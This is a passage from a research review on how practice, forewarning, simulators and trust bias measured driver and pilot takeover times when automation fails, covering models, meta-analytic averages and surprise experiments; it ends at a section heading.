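N-SEEV also has no rule for learning. The analyst must set the expectancy value, which cannot go below zero, so the model gives a pilot in the first week and one in the tenth year the same miss rate. It also assumes that people notice whatever they look at, although some participants in the Berlin experiments opened every relevant reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Wickens and colleagues used the model to project miss rates for future procedures. For a single pilot who had to monitor a display of nearby traffic, it gave a miss rate of 52% for surprising events outside the window, and 83% if the pilot was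 also dealing with an engine failure. Such projections can rank procedures but cannot supply a probability for a safety argument.

### Trust that changes with each success and failure

Models of trust do have a rule for learning. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes three regularities in people's ratings: trust at one moment depends on trust just before, failures lower it more than successes raise it, and it settles with repeated use of the same system. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) turns them into a formula. After each task, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 follows a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β, and this mean:

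mean trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight wₛ to α and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. If w_f is much larger than wₛ, one failure can undo many successes. The modellers estimate the weights separately for each person.

If a person starts at α = 2 and β = 2, with assumed weights of 1 for a success and 10 for a failure, twenty successes raise mean trust from 0.50 to 0.92. A failure then cuts it to 0.65, and twenty more successes bring it back to only 0.78. If the failure instead comes after 5,000 successes, mean trust falls only from 0.9996 to 0.998. The model never discards old evidence, so a failure has less effect as successes accumulate. Under this model, then, one failure does not correct over-trust in long-term users.

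*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) provides a limited test. Forty drivers used a simulated Level 3 system and could watch videos while it drove. On the third drive, which lasted about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early in the drive or late. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one (p = 0.63), whereas the formula with fixed weights implies a smaller drop after a longer good record. However, the confidence interval allows for a difference of ten points in either direction, and the late failure came only about eight minutes after the early one would have. Drivers had also seen the car drift slightly on the previous drive. The study does not establish how trust would respond to a failure after a year of use.

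Trust began to recover within ten seconds of the end of the second swerve and eventually returned to its earlier level. The drivers looked at the road more while the system was failing, then went back to their videos. The Berlin participants kept up their extra checking after a failure, perhaps because they had been told to check, while the drivers were allowed to look away. A first failure may therefore help people handle a second one for minutes in one job and for hours in another.

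### Surprise as accumulating evidence

Recent driver models treat a response as the result of surprising evidence building up. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) measures response time from the first evidence that conflicts with what the driver expects. This gives a principled starting time for silent failures, although someone still has to establish what the driver expected.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues applied the idea to adaptive cruise control that silently stops braking. In their model, a quantity A grows until it reaches 1, at which point the driver brakes:

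dA/dt = k ε(t) − m + noise

Here ε(t) is the looming prediction error. Looming is the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view, and the error is the difference between the looming that the driver sees and the looming that the driver expected. The gain k sets how strongly the error counts, and m stands for other evidence for or against braking. The researchers built two alternative versions for drivers whose adaptive cruise control silently fails:

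- In the looming prediction model, drivers expect the looming that a working system would allow. When the car ahead brakes, they attribute the early part of its growth to normal operation and accumulate only the excess. The gain stays at 2.7, its value for drivers who control their own distance.
- In the lower gain model, drivers expect no looming, but monitoring has dulled them, so the gain drops to 1.1.

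The looming prediction model and the lower gain model turn two of the four explanations, wrong expectation and reduced arousal respectively, into competing equations. Their predictions differ when the car ahead brakes harder. If the error ε were constant and m were zero, the time to brake would be 1/(kε), where k is the gain. At an error of 0.1 per second, lowering the gain from 2.7 to 1.1 adds 5.4 seconds, but at 0.3 it adds only 1.8. The lower gain model therefore implies that the delay due to automation shrinks markedly as the emergency grows more severe, while the looming prediction model implies a much weaker change.

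In a simulator experiment, drivers braked later with adaptive cruise control than with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed. Both models had predicted this delay but overestimated how long drivers would take to brake, so the researchers refitted them. Both then fitted the data well, and the looming prediction model did so with the same parameters for adaptive as for ordinary cruise control. This favours wrong expectations as the simpler explanation but does not rule out reduced arousal. The looming prediction model assumes that drivers know perfectly how a working system behaves. New owners do not, so if the model is right, they might notice a silent failure sooner than experienced owners.

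*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the choice between braking and swerving in manual driving. The simulated driver predicts where other vehicles will go, with a bias towards lawful behaviour. It accumulates surprise as its current plan looks worse, and makes a new plan when the surprise reaches a threshold. In one run, after a car ahead brakes, the simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move a foot between the pedals, a total response time of 1.4 seconds. The bias towards lawful behaviour has the same role as low expectancy. If an oncoming car drifts across the line, the simulated driver at first steers as though the car will go back.

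Some models of takeover do not include expectancy. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first seconds after a handover in terms of errors in judging distance, an aversion to fast-approaching objects and a delay between decision and action. Its model re-estimates these as the driver steers and brakes, and in a study with 41 participants it predicted hazardous takeovers earlier than a version without the updating. The model does not use the driver's history of failures. A driver's surprise might show up as a longer delay, but only once the takeover has begun.

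### How forewarning and repetition alter the inputs

Announcing and repeating takeovers in an experiment changes the quantities these models depend on. Telling participants that the system will hand over control raises p in the Hick-Hyman law and lifts the expectancy value in N-SEEV above zero. Each further takeover raises both again, and a failure also lowers trust. Practice runs make the procedure familiar, and a short session leaves little time for vigilance to decline. Almost all of these changes make participants faster or more attentive than an owner who meets the same failure unprepared.

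Modellers have seen the effect of repetition in their own data. Schumann and colleagues tested their model on an experiment in which 52 drivers each met three conflicts at intersections. They kept only each driver's first response because response times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition, a sign that drivers had begun to anticipate the conflict. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had to pool five experiments for the same reason. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* notes that reliable estimates of how people respond to failures of different severity require several repetitions of the same conditions, but that participants who meet only a few types of failure may become highly practised at responding to them.

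A designer cannot correct for the first-failure effect by adding a constant to the measured times, because the right correction depends on which explanation dominates, and that varies with the event. Practice may matter most for an announced request, and a manufacturer could provide it. Expectancy and trust probably matter more for a silent failure after a year of smooth driving, and a training session on the day of purchase would do little about either by then.

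## Driving-simulator studies with repeated, expected takeovers

Most published takeover times for cars come from simulator experiments in which each participant is told in advance that the car will hand back control and takes over six to twelve times in a single visit.

### From the briefing to the last trial

A recent Delft experiment shows the usual pattern. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 drivers in a simulator without motion. They first told participants what the simulated Level 3 system could and could not do. Participants learned a memory task, watching a blue box move around a screen and pressing a button when it returned to an earlier position. They then had a ten-minute practice drive to get used to the simulator and to taking over.

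Each participant then completed nine trials, in which the car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the participant did the memory task. At a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, three beeps sounded and "Please Take Over!" appeared on the windscreen. A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead. The participant dropped the task, pulled out to the left, passed the crash, returned to the right-hand lane and handed control back to the car. During a break, the participant rated the takeover and said how much more or less time they would have liked. The trials differed in traffic density and memory-task difficulty, but all nine required the same manoeuvre.

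Du, Yang and Zhou (2020) used a more varied set of events in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*. Their 102 participants were students with an average age of 23. The researchers told them that they did not need to watch the road or take over unless the car asked them to. After a two-minute practice of a memory task and a five-minute practice drive, each student completed two drives of 10 to 20 minutes, with four takeovers in each. The events included cyclists ahead, roadworks, a swerving vehicle, missing lane markings and sensor errors on curves. The ten students who did best on the memory task would earn an extra $20, which gave students a reason to keep their eyes off the road.

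In each cycle of this experiment, the student switched on the automation, an audio command signaled the start of the memory task, and about 90 seconds later the car issued a takeover request with a lead time of four or seven seconds. After one or two cycles, a student could work out that the command meant a takeover in about a minute and a half, although Du and colleagues describe the request as unexpected.

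Two more recent papers follow the same design. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) tested where to display the takeover request in one experiment and how early to issue it in another. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers encountered either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle.

| Experiment | Participants | Takeovers each | Preparation | Time budget |
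|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 57 | 9 | Ten-minute practice drive | 7 s |
| Du and colleagues | 102 | 8 | Five-minute practice drive | 4 or 7 s |
| Gomaa and colleagues, displays | 29 | 8 | Tutorial drive | 7 s |
| Gomaa and colleagues, time budgets | 37 | 12 | Tutorial drive | 4, 8 or 12 s |
| Azimi and colleagues | 38 | 6 | Two minutes of manual driving | Set by the distance to the hazard |

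### How often the request comes

In the Delft experiment, the car drove itself for an average of 45 seconds before each takeover request, a rate of 80 requests per hour of automated driving. The nine trials together included less than seven minutes of automated driving before the requests. The Michigan students received four requests in 10 to 20 minutes, or 12 to 24 an hour.

Assuming that an owner uses a conditional system for an hour every working day and receives one unplanned request a week, the Delft participants met requests 400 times as often. At one unplanned request per 1,000 hours, the ratio is 80,000. Planned requests, at a motorway exit or when a traffic jam clears, may come on every trip, but the driver can usually see them coming and they are seldom urgent.

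Researchers use a high rate of takeovers because it yields more data from each expensive hour in the simulator and lets them compare the same person across conditions, so that differences between people do not obscure the result.

### The meta-analysis behind the 2.72-second average

Most researchers quote a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which comes from Zhang and colleagues' review of the literature up to December 2018. They examined 299 records and kept 129 experiments, which gave 520 mean takeover times from 4,556 participants. The 2.72 seconds is the average of those means, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

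Each of the 520 values is the average for one experimental condition, so the standard deviation describes how conditions differ and doesn't directly measure how drivers differ. Liang and colleagues mistakenly describe the values as 520 takeovers. Individual drivers vary more than averages do, so the range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds understates the range of human takeover times. Zhang and colleagues gave every mean the same weight, whether it came from 20 people or more than 100.

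The protocols in the meta-analysis resemble those above. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each participant completed several conditions. Forty experiments used a simulator on a moving platform and only five used a real car. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore mainly describes people in simulators who had already taken over at least once or would do so again.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, correlated features of the conditions with takeover times across all experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combined both approaches. The comparisons within experiments are the best evidence of cause and effect, because the participants and equipment stay the same or nearly the same.

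| Comparison within the same experiments | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long instead of short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s (five or fewer experiments) |
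| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s (five or fewer experiments) |

Having taken over once therefore has about three quarters as much effect as not holding a phone. At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres, or about eight car lengths, in one second. Being able to anticipate the request saves 19 or 20 metres. Adding the two figures would overstate the gain, because a participant who has taken over once also anticipates the next request.

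The one-second figure is based on between 6 and 17 of the 129 experiments, because the researchers' significance test could give a positive result only with six or more experiments and no comparison had more than 17. In their abstract, they say that all three methods showed the effect of earlier takeovers, but only the comparison within experiments supports it. The 18 features they coded for the correlations and the model include age, the type of request and the driver's task, but not how many takeovers a participant had already experienced.

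For the same reason, the 2.72-second average is not adjusted for the order of takeovers. It mixes first, second and eighth takeovers in proportions that nobody has calculated. If the typical takeover times behind the 2026 review's recommended buffer contain such a mixture, it affects the buffer too.

### What repetition does to the average

Because people learn during a session, researchers usually vary the order of the trials. Liang and colleagues used a Latin square, which places each condition equally often in each position. Du and colleagues used a similar scheme and also had half the students meet the events in reverse order. Every condition then benefits equally from practice, so a comparison between light and heavy traffic is fair. But practice still makes every condition's average lower than it would be for people taking over for the first time.

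A small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a person's first takeover takes one second longer than each later one, and that all later ones are equally fast. The average over *n* takeovers is then shorter than the first by

(*n* − 1)/*n* seconds

which is 0.88 seconds for eight takeovers and 0.89 for nine. If people practise taking over before the recording starts, the data contain no first takeover at all, and the shortfall is the full second. Practice takeovers could also hide part of the effect in the meta-analysis, because comparing a practised participant's "first" takeover with the next understates the cost of a true first.

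Liang and colleagues note as a limitation that "residual learning or anticipation effects may persist" despite the practice drive, the varied order and the random timing. They do not say whether these effects would lengthen or shorten their takeover times, but the meta-analysis suggests the times would be too short. They also present the practice drive as a remedy for learning effects. It helps in comparing conditions, because it brings everyone to a similar level before the trials begin, but it adds to the error in estimating how long an unpractised driver needs.

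According to Zhang and colleagues, *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2018) used data from six simulator experiments to test seven possible influences on takeover time. Time budget, traffic density and repetition were significant predictors, while age, the physical and mental load of the driver's other task, and the car's lane had only minor effects. All six experiments used the same obstacle, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. Participants could therefore learn the specific solution as well as the general skill, and repetition might have a smaller effect if every takeover presented a new problem.

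The recent experiments each recorded six or more takeovers per person, so their data could show how takeovers change from trial to trial. Liang et al., Du et al. and Gomaa et al. instead organise their analyses by condition, such as traffic density, task or display. Plotting the existing takeover times against trial number would show whether the improvement ends after one takeover or continues, and how much slower the first recorded takeover was.

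Takeover quality would need the same treatment, because a faster second takeover is not necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered hazardously. Participants who have learned that the obstacle is always a crash in their own lane might begin to swerve before checking the mirror. They might also become smoother with practice. Every driver in the Delft experiment avoided the crash, but they had all practised, so this is weak evidence about how a new owner would manage the same lane change.

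Silent failures are harder to repeat in an experiment than announced requests. A request confirms what participants already know, that the car will ask for help when it needs it. After a silent failure they know that it sometimes doesn't, so they have reason to watch the road in every later trial. Within the same experiments, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across all 520 mean takeover times, however, takeovers without a request were faster on average, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75. This is probably because experiments without a request mostly simulated partial automation, where drivers were supposed to be watching the road and less often had another task. A designer who read only the overall averages could wrongly conclude that warnings slow drivers down.

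### Drivers who never respond

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their mean takeover times are too short because they exclude participants who never reacted. They also warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot support inferences about crash likelihood or general guidelines for a safe time budget.

In an experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, 29 participants typed city names or searched for a letter on a tablet until a warning appeared, either in their line of sight on the simulated windscreen or on a second tablet beside the steering wheel. They then had seven seconds to press a button on the wheel. Participants missed 18 of 232 takeover requests (8%), even though they had practised and knew that requests would come. Three of the misses occurred with the windscreen display and 15 with the second tablet.

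Among drivers who responded, mean takeover times for the two displays were 2.59 and 2.78 seconds, a difference of 0.19 seconds. When the researchers counted each miss as a takeover time of seven seconds, the difference rose to 0.62 seconds and became statistically significant. Seven seconds is a lenient value for someone who never took over, so even the larger difference understates the tablet's disadvantage.

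Leaving out missed requests can also exaggerate a difference in response time. Drivers who responded took 2.43 seconds in the easier environment and 2.92 in the harder one, a significant gap of 0.49 seconds. But 11 requests were missed in the easier environment and 7 in the harder one. When these misses were counted as seven-second responses, the gap shrank to 0.30 seconds and was no longer significant.

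Gomaa and colleagues take the agreement between their overall mean of 2.69 seconds and the meta-analysis's 2.72 seconds as support for their results. But the same bias affects both figures. Counting the 18 misses at seven seconds raises the experiment's mean to about 3.0 seconds. Also, two sets of forewarned, practised participants can agree closely without resembling drivers on the road.

When the researchers sorted participants into two groups by their gaze patterns, one group of 15 accounted for 14 of the 18 misses. The groups overlapped considerably, so the division is rough. If some drivers miss requests far more often than others, an average miss rate describes neither kind of driver well.

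Routine data cleaning can unintentionally remove the same cases. Azimi and colleagues excluded trials in which they could identify no control input after the request. They also excluded trials without a valid outcome, which they defined as stopping before the obstacle, changing lanes before reaching it or getting past it. Under that definition, trials in which the driver hit the obstacle might also be excluded. These rules suit a study of how drivers carry out a takeover, but the remaining trials cannot show how often drivers fail to take over.

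Another common step is winsorising, which replaces extreme values with less extreme ones so that they don't dominate the average. Gomaa and colleagues did this before calculating how much time drivers had left in their experiment on time budgets. A very slow response may be a measurement error, but it may also be the most important observation in the experiment for estimating how much time drivers need.

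Some data are missing for other reasons. Du and colleagues could use only 683 of their 816 takeovers, mainly because of motion sickness and equipment faults. A simulator crash, for example, has little to do with how well a person takes over, so such losses are less likely to distort takeover times.

### More time, slower takeovers

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. In the most extreme examples that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign did so after 0.87 seconds, while others who saw a 60-second countdown took over after an average of 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing, as research on braking does, between how fast drivers can act and how fast they want to act. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, adjust the seat and look at the traffic before they take control.

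An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the pattern at the budgets that researchers use most:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

These means come from different experiments, whereas Gomaa and colleagues varied the budget for the same people, with a countdown on the screen and no hazard ahead. With budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, drivers took over after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds on average, leaving 1.27, 4.61 and 8.27 seconds. Tripling the budget added only about one second to the average takeover time, which suggests that most drivers did not wait for the countdown to end, although some did.

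Mean takeover times depend partly on the time budget, so they do not measure how long a driver needs. With a four-second budget, a driver who needs five seconds either rushes or is recorded as a non-response, so no value can exceed four. With a 12-second budget, the mean includes time that the driver chose to take. Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds on the road, while experiments usually give seven, so even for the same driver the laboratory times would probably be a little short.

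Repetition may also affect how drivers use the time budget. After a few trials, a participant in the Delft experiment could learn that a request always left about seven seconds and that a lane change would solve the problem. A driver receiving a first request knows neither, and may spend several seconds working out how urgent it is or brake hard unnecessarily.

Even the practised Delft drivers wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferred budget followed roughly the line

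preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

so someone who took over in three seconds would have liked 8.7. Performance and comfort were best when five to six seconds remained after the takeover. From this, Liang and colleagues derived a rule for a car that can predict how long its driver will take. It adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one.

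The rule allows for some error in the prediction. If the car predicts a takeover time of 2.7 seconds, it allows 9.05, and a first-time driver who takes a second longer than predicted still has 5.35 seconds left, within the range that worked best. If it predicts 3.1 seconds, it allows only 8.40, and the same delay leaves 4.30. Because the buffer drops at a predicted time of three seconds, a driver predicted to be slightly slower gets almost a second less in total. A manufacturer could smooth out the drop, but a prediction based on practised participants would still be too short for a new owner, and no buffer helps a driver who does not respond.

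### When practised participants are the right comparison

An average from practised participants could describe an experienced driver better than one response from a surprised beginner. An owner who has used a conditional automation system in traffic jams for a year, for example, may have taken over hundreds of times. Whether the average fits such a driver depends on how many takeover requests of a given kind the driver receives.

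Suppose that requests arrive at random and at the same rate for everyone, and that the average driver meets λ of them over the period of interest. The share of drivers who meet at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and each of those drivers has exactly one first request. The share of all requests that are somebody's first is therefore

(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

| Average requests per driver (λ) | Share of requests that are a first |
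|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 9 | 11% |
| 50 | 2% |

An experiment with nine takeovers and no practice has the same share of first takeovers as a fleet whose drivers each meet about nine requests. For a routine request that comes fifty times a year, first takeovers hardly affect the average, and the experiment's figure may even be too cautious. For an emergency that only one driver in ten will ever meet, nearly every case is a first, so the experiment includes too few first takeovers. The calculation has to treat each kind of event separately, because fifty calm handovers at motorway exits may teach a driver the procedure but do little to make the driver expect an urgent request, such as one for a crash seven seconds ahead.

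The comparison with an experienced owner also holds only if the effects of practice last from one request to the next. Requests are a minute or two apart in the simulator but may be weeks apart on the road, long enough for any extra alertness to fade. A participant in a ninth trial therefore has an experienced owner's familiarity with the controls and the alertness of someone who took over a minute ago. Participants and owners are most alike when requests are frequent, announced and similar, and the repeated-trial average is then a reasonable estimate for established users. A manufacturer still has to allow for a slower response the first time someone who buys, borrows or hires the car takes over.

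## Surprised participants, real vehicles and longer use

Participants in takeover experiments usually expect the takeover request, sit in a simulator and attend only one session. Some researchers have changed one of these conditions and kept most of the others, which gives some idea of how much forewarning, the simulator and short use each distort the results.

### The same stall, announced and unannounced

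Airline pilots practise a standard set of emergencies and usually know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave pilots the same abnormal events both in this familiar form and unexpectedly. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the pilots responded more slowly to the unexpected events and had trouble applying procedures they had learned. It also notes that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

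Landman and colleagues built that check into their own experiment. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, met the same aerodynamic stall twice in a moving simulator, once announced and once as a surprise, in an order that varied between pilots. They first practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls, and repeated the last until they got it right. Before the announced stall, the experimenters told the pilot that the aircraft would stall as it crossed a landmark. For the surprise, they had told the pilots that a separate session on illusions of movement would follow the practice. The pilot was climbing towards the landmark, expecting an illusion, when the experimenters asked for a motion sickness rating from a scale beside the throttles. At that moment a strong tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed.

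On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 for the unannounced stall and 1.4 for the announced one. When the stall was unannounced, they took 4.1 seconds to make their first control input, compared with 2.0 seconds when it was announced, and they followed the recovery procedure less closely.

| Step in the recovery | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
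| Pushed the nose down before anything else | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, without a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of these criteria when surprised, and 14 met fewer. All of them still recovered safely, losing an average of 1,693 feet of altitude after the surprise and 1,508 feet after the announcement.

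Some of the 2.1-second delay comes from distraction, because the experimenters drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments only in the surprise condition. Distraction is less of a problem for the results on the order of the recovery steps, although a pilot who looks up late may face a steeper bank and want to correct that first. The pilots had no forewarning in the surprise condition, but they were still in a simulator and had practised very recently. Each had recovered from several stalls within the hour, so unfamiliarity with the procedure is unlikely to explain the difference. However, several pilots struggled even with the announced stall, and Landman and colleagues accept that full proficiency might have protected them from the effect of surprise. No automation failed in this experiment, so its results concern surprise in general and include no takeover time.

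### Braking for an unexpected object

Drivers who are already in control also respond more slowly to events they do not expect. Green's review (2000), which Markkula et al. (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, describe as much cited, estimated typical braking times at three levels of expectation:

- 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event that the driver fully anticipates
- 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event, such as brake lights ahead
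- 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object that suddenly enters the car's path

Surprise therefore doubles the braking time. At 100 km/h, the extra 0.75 seconds takes the car about 21 metres further.

The estimates come from many experiments whose events differ in urgency as well as in expectation. Critics objected that the review paid too little attention to urgency. For example, drivers who are close to the stop line when a traffic light turns yellow have a median response time below one second, even though nobody told them when the light would change. Four braking studies in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, on controlled and open roads, found a similarly short mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object.

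Road researchers took care not to alert their participants. In *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, participants drove their own cars on real roads as they normally would, and a long preliminary drive put them at ease before the braking incident. This design avoids the simulator, the unfamiliar car and the forewarning, but it also lacks automation, so drivers are already watching the road with a foot near the pedals.

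In a virtual driving simulation, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) found that unmet expectations about distractors slowed braking but made lane-keeping more precise (*Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*). An experimenter who measures only lane-keeping could therefore miss the slower braking that surprise causes.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and did not act

Drivers supervising highly reliable automation can crash into something they are looking at. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automation. On a test track in Sweden, each supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about three seconds away.

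In the first of three experiments, the car braked by itself. In the other two, 76 drivers had to steer or brake, and 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 19% to 39%.

All 76 drivers were told to supervise the car and intervene when necessary. Sixty had also attended a class about a week earlier on the system's limits, including objects in the lane. The experimenters sent reminders to drivers who looked away too long, and 30 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands in place, but the crash rate was similar with and without the hands-on-wheel rule.

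Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, coded the videos of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. Almost all the drivers who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and only drivers who reported high trust crashed. However, the trust ratings were given after the event, so drivers who had crashed may have reported more trust than they had felt because it explained what they did.

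These drivers failed to respond to a hazard they had seen, which N-SEEV does not allow for. The crashes are also evidence that low expectancy does not fully explain poor responses to a first failure. If drivers crashed only because they thought a failure unlikely, a class about objects in the lane should have helped a great deal. Over-trust fits the crashes better, because drivers can know that a system has limits and still believe it will handle the object in front of them. But every driver received some instruction, so the experiment cannot show how many more would have crashed without any.

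*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports similar waiting among members of the public. The researchers recruited 96 drivers around Blacksburg, Virginia, and gave them a modified production car with partial automation. Some drivers received accurate training on the steering system's abilities, while others heard that it could do more or less than it really could. They drove first on public roads and then on a closed track, where the experimenters asked them to text, watch a video or just drive. In the seventh of twelve trials, either the steering failed and the car left its lane, or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one.

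Neither the training nor the system's real ability changed how quickly drivers responded. Several drivers who were looking ahead did not brake for the slow vehicle and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". After the event, drivers in every group kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more than before, but their trust did not change significantly. Every driver experienced a surprise event, so there was no comparison group for testing whether attention would have risen anyway as the session went on.

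The experiment used no simulator or announced request, but it still took place on a closed track, with a safety driver in the back who had a second steering wheel. The experimenters also added an artificial condition by asking drivers to do things that the maker of a partially automated car forbids.

### A warned driver in a real car

The Chalmers researchers then used the same track and the same swerving lead vehicle to test conditional automation. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) analysed data from 48 Volvo employees in three groups. Thirty-three rode for half an hour in a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a driver hidden in the back seat. They could read, use a phone or do anything else they liked. The other 15 steered themselves, with adaptive cruise control to keep their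 distance.

Seventeen of the 33 drivers received a takeover request nine seconds before the car would reach the balloon car, and the other 16 received it 18 seconds before. To take over, a driver had to press two buttons on the steering wheel together for 0.6 seconds. The lead vehicle moved aside three seconds before the car would reach the balloon car.

| Average | Cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
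|---|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel after the request | – | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Automation off after the request | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Steering began after the lead vehicle moved | 0.47 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
| Time left to the obstacle when steering began | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |

Nobody crashed, but seventeen drivers without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 16%. Three people in the 18-second group needed ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. Two failed at the first press of the buttons, and the third had a phone and a notebook in hand and both feet up on the seat. Pipkorn and colleagues think that these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, with a nine-second request. The experimenters assigned drivers to groups at random, so if request timing has no effect on who is slow, all three would land in the 18-second group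 about one time in ten. The nine-second group may therefore have avoided crashes partly by luck.

This experiment did not use a simulator, a forced secondary task, repeated hazards or a very short automated drive. However, the drivers were still forewarned that a request could come at any time, and they had practised switching the automation on and off several times beforehand. They were also employees of a car manufacturer, and a test leader sat behind them.

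The cruise-control group helps explain the crashes in the earlier experiment. These 15 drivers had no request or warning, yet all steered around the balloon car. If they had crashed at the 28% rate of the drivers who supervised a near-perfect system, there would have been a less than 1% chance that all 15 avoided a crash. Cruise control never steers, so these drivers knew they had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The request seems to have made this clear to the drivers of the automated car too, since 32 of the 33 said afterwards that they had understood the need to act.

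### Simulators can err in either direction

Martens and Zhang (2020) report in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that three of the five real-car experiments behind the 2.72-second average took place on public roads and two on test tracks. They ask whether the simulator results have only relative validity, and list as a separate limitation that participants knew they were in an experiment.

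Some artificial features make simulated takeovers too fast, and others make them too slow. Participants respond faster when they expect a request. They have less reason to hurry when they cannot get hurt, and compulsory secondary tasks may also slow them down. On the Swedish test track, 11 of the 33 drivers were already looking at the road when the request came, although nobody had told them to. Few drivers would be looking at the road in a simulator with a compulsory visual task.

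Imperfect simulator graphics and motion are another source of error. *Affording Realistic Stopping Behavior* attributes some of the difference between simulated and real braking to biased perception of distance, speed and acceleration. Drivers who made the same stop in a real car and in a simulator braked later and harder in the simulator, and pressed the pedal several times instead of slowing steadily.

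If *e* is the time that expectation saves and *r* the time that a lack of danger adds, then

simulator time = real time − *e* + *r*

If *e* is 1.5 seconds and *r* is 0.5, the simulator's figure is one second too short; if *e* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.0, it is half a second too long. If the two are equal, the errors cancel and the figure is correct, but it will be wrong as soon as either changes. A match between simulator and road in one experiment therefore does not validate the simulator for a driver nobody has forewarned, because *e* is then zero.

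Pipkorn and colleagues compared their test-track results with published simulator work. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a seven-second request steered 1.47 seconds later than manual drivers, and their peak accelerations were two to three times as high. On the track, drivers with a nine-second request steered only 0.28 seconds later than the cruise-control group, with accelerations about 1.2 times as high. A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues, mostly of simulator studies, implies that nine extra seconds of time budget should lengthen takeover time by 2.43 seconds. The increase on the track was 0.58 seconds, with a 95% interval of −0.63 to 1.8 that excludes the predicted value.

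These gaps cannot be attributed to the simulator alone. In most simulator experiments the request and the hazard appear together, so the time a driver spends finding the wheel reduces the time left to avoid the crash. On the track, the request came at least six seconds before the hazard appeared, and drivers had the car under control by then. Simulator drivers could also switch the automation off by braking or steering, which allowed them to wait, whereas track drivers had to press the buttons first. The cruise-control baseline differs from manual driving too.

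A direct comparison would assign drivers at random to a simulator or a car and give both groups the same briefing, takeover request, hazard and controls. This would still measure the simulator's effect only on forewarned drivers. To find *e* and *r* separately, researchers would need four groups, with forewarned and unsuspecting drivers in both the simulator and the car.

### Use over several days

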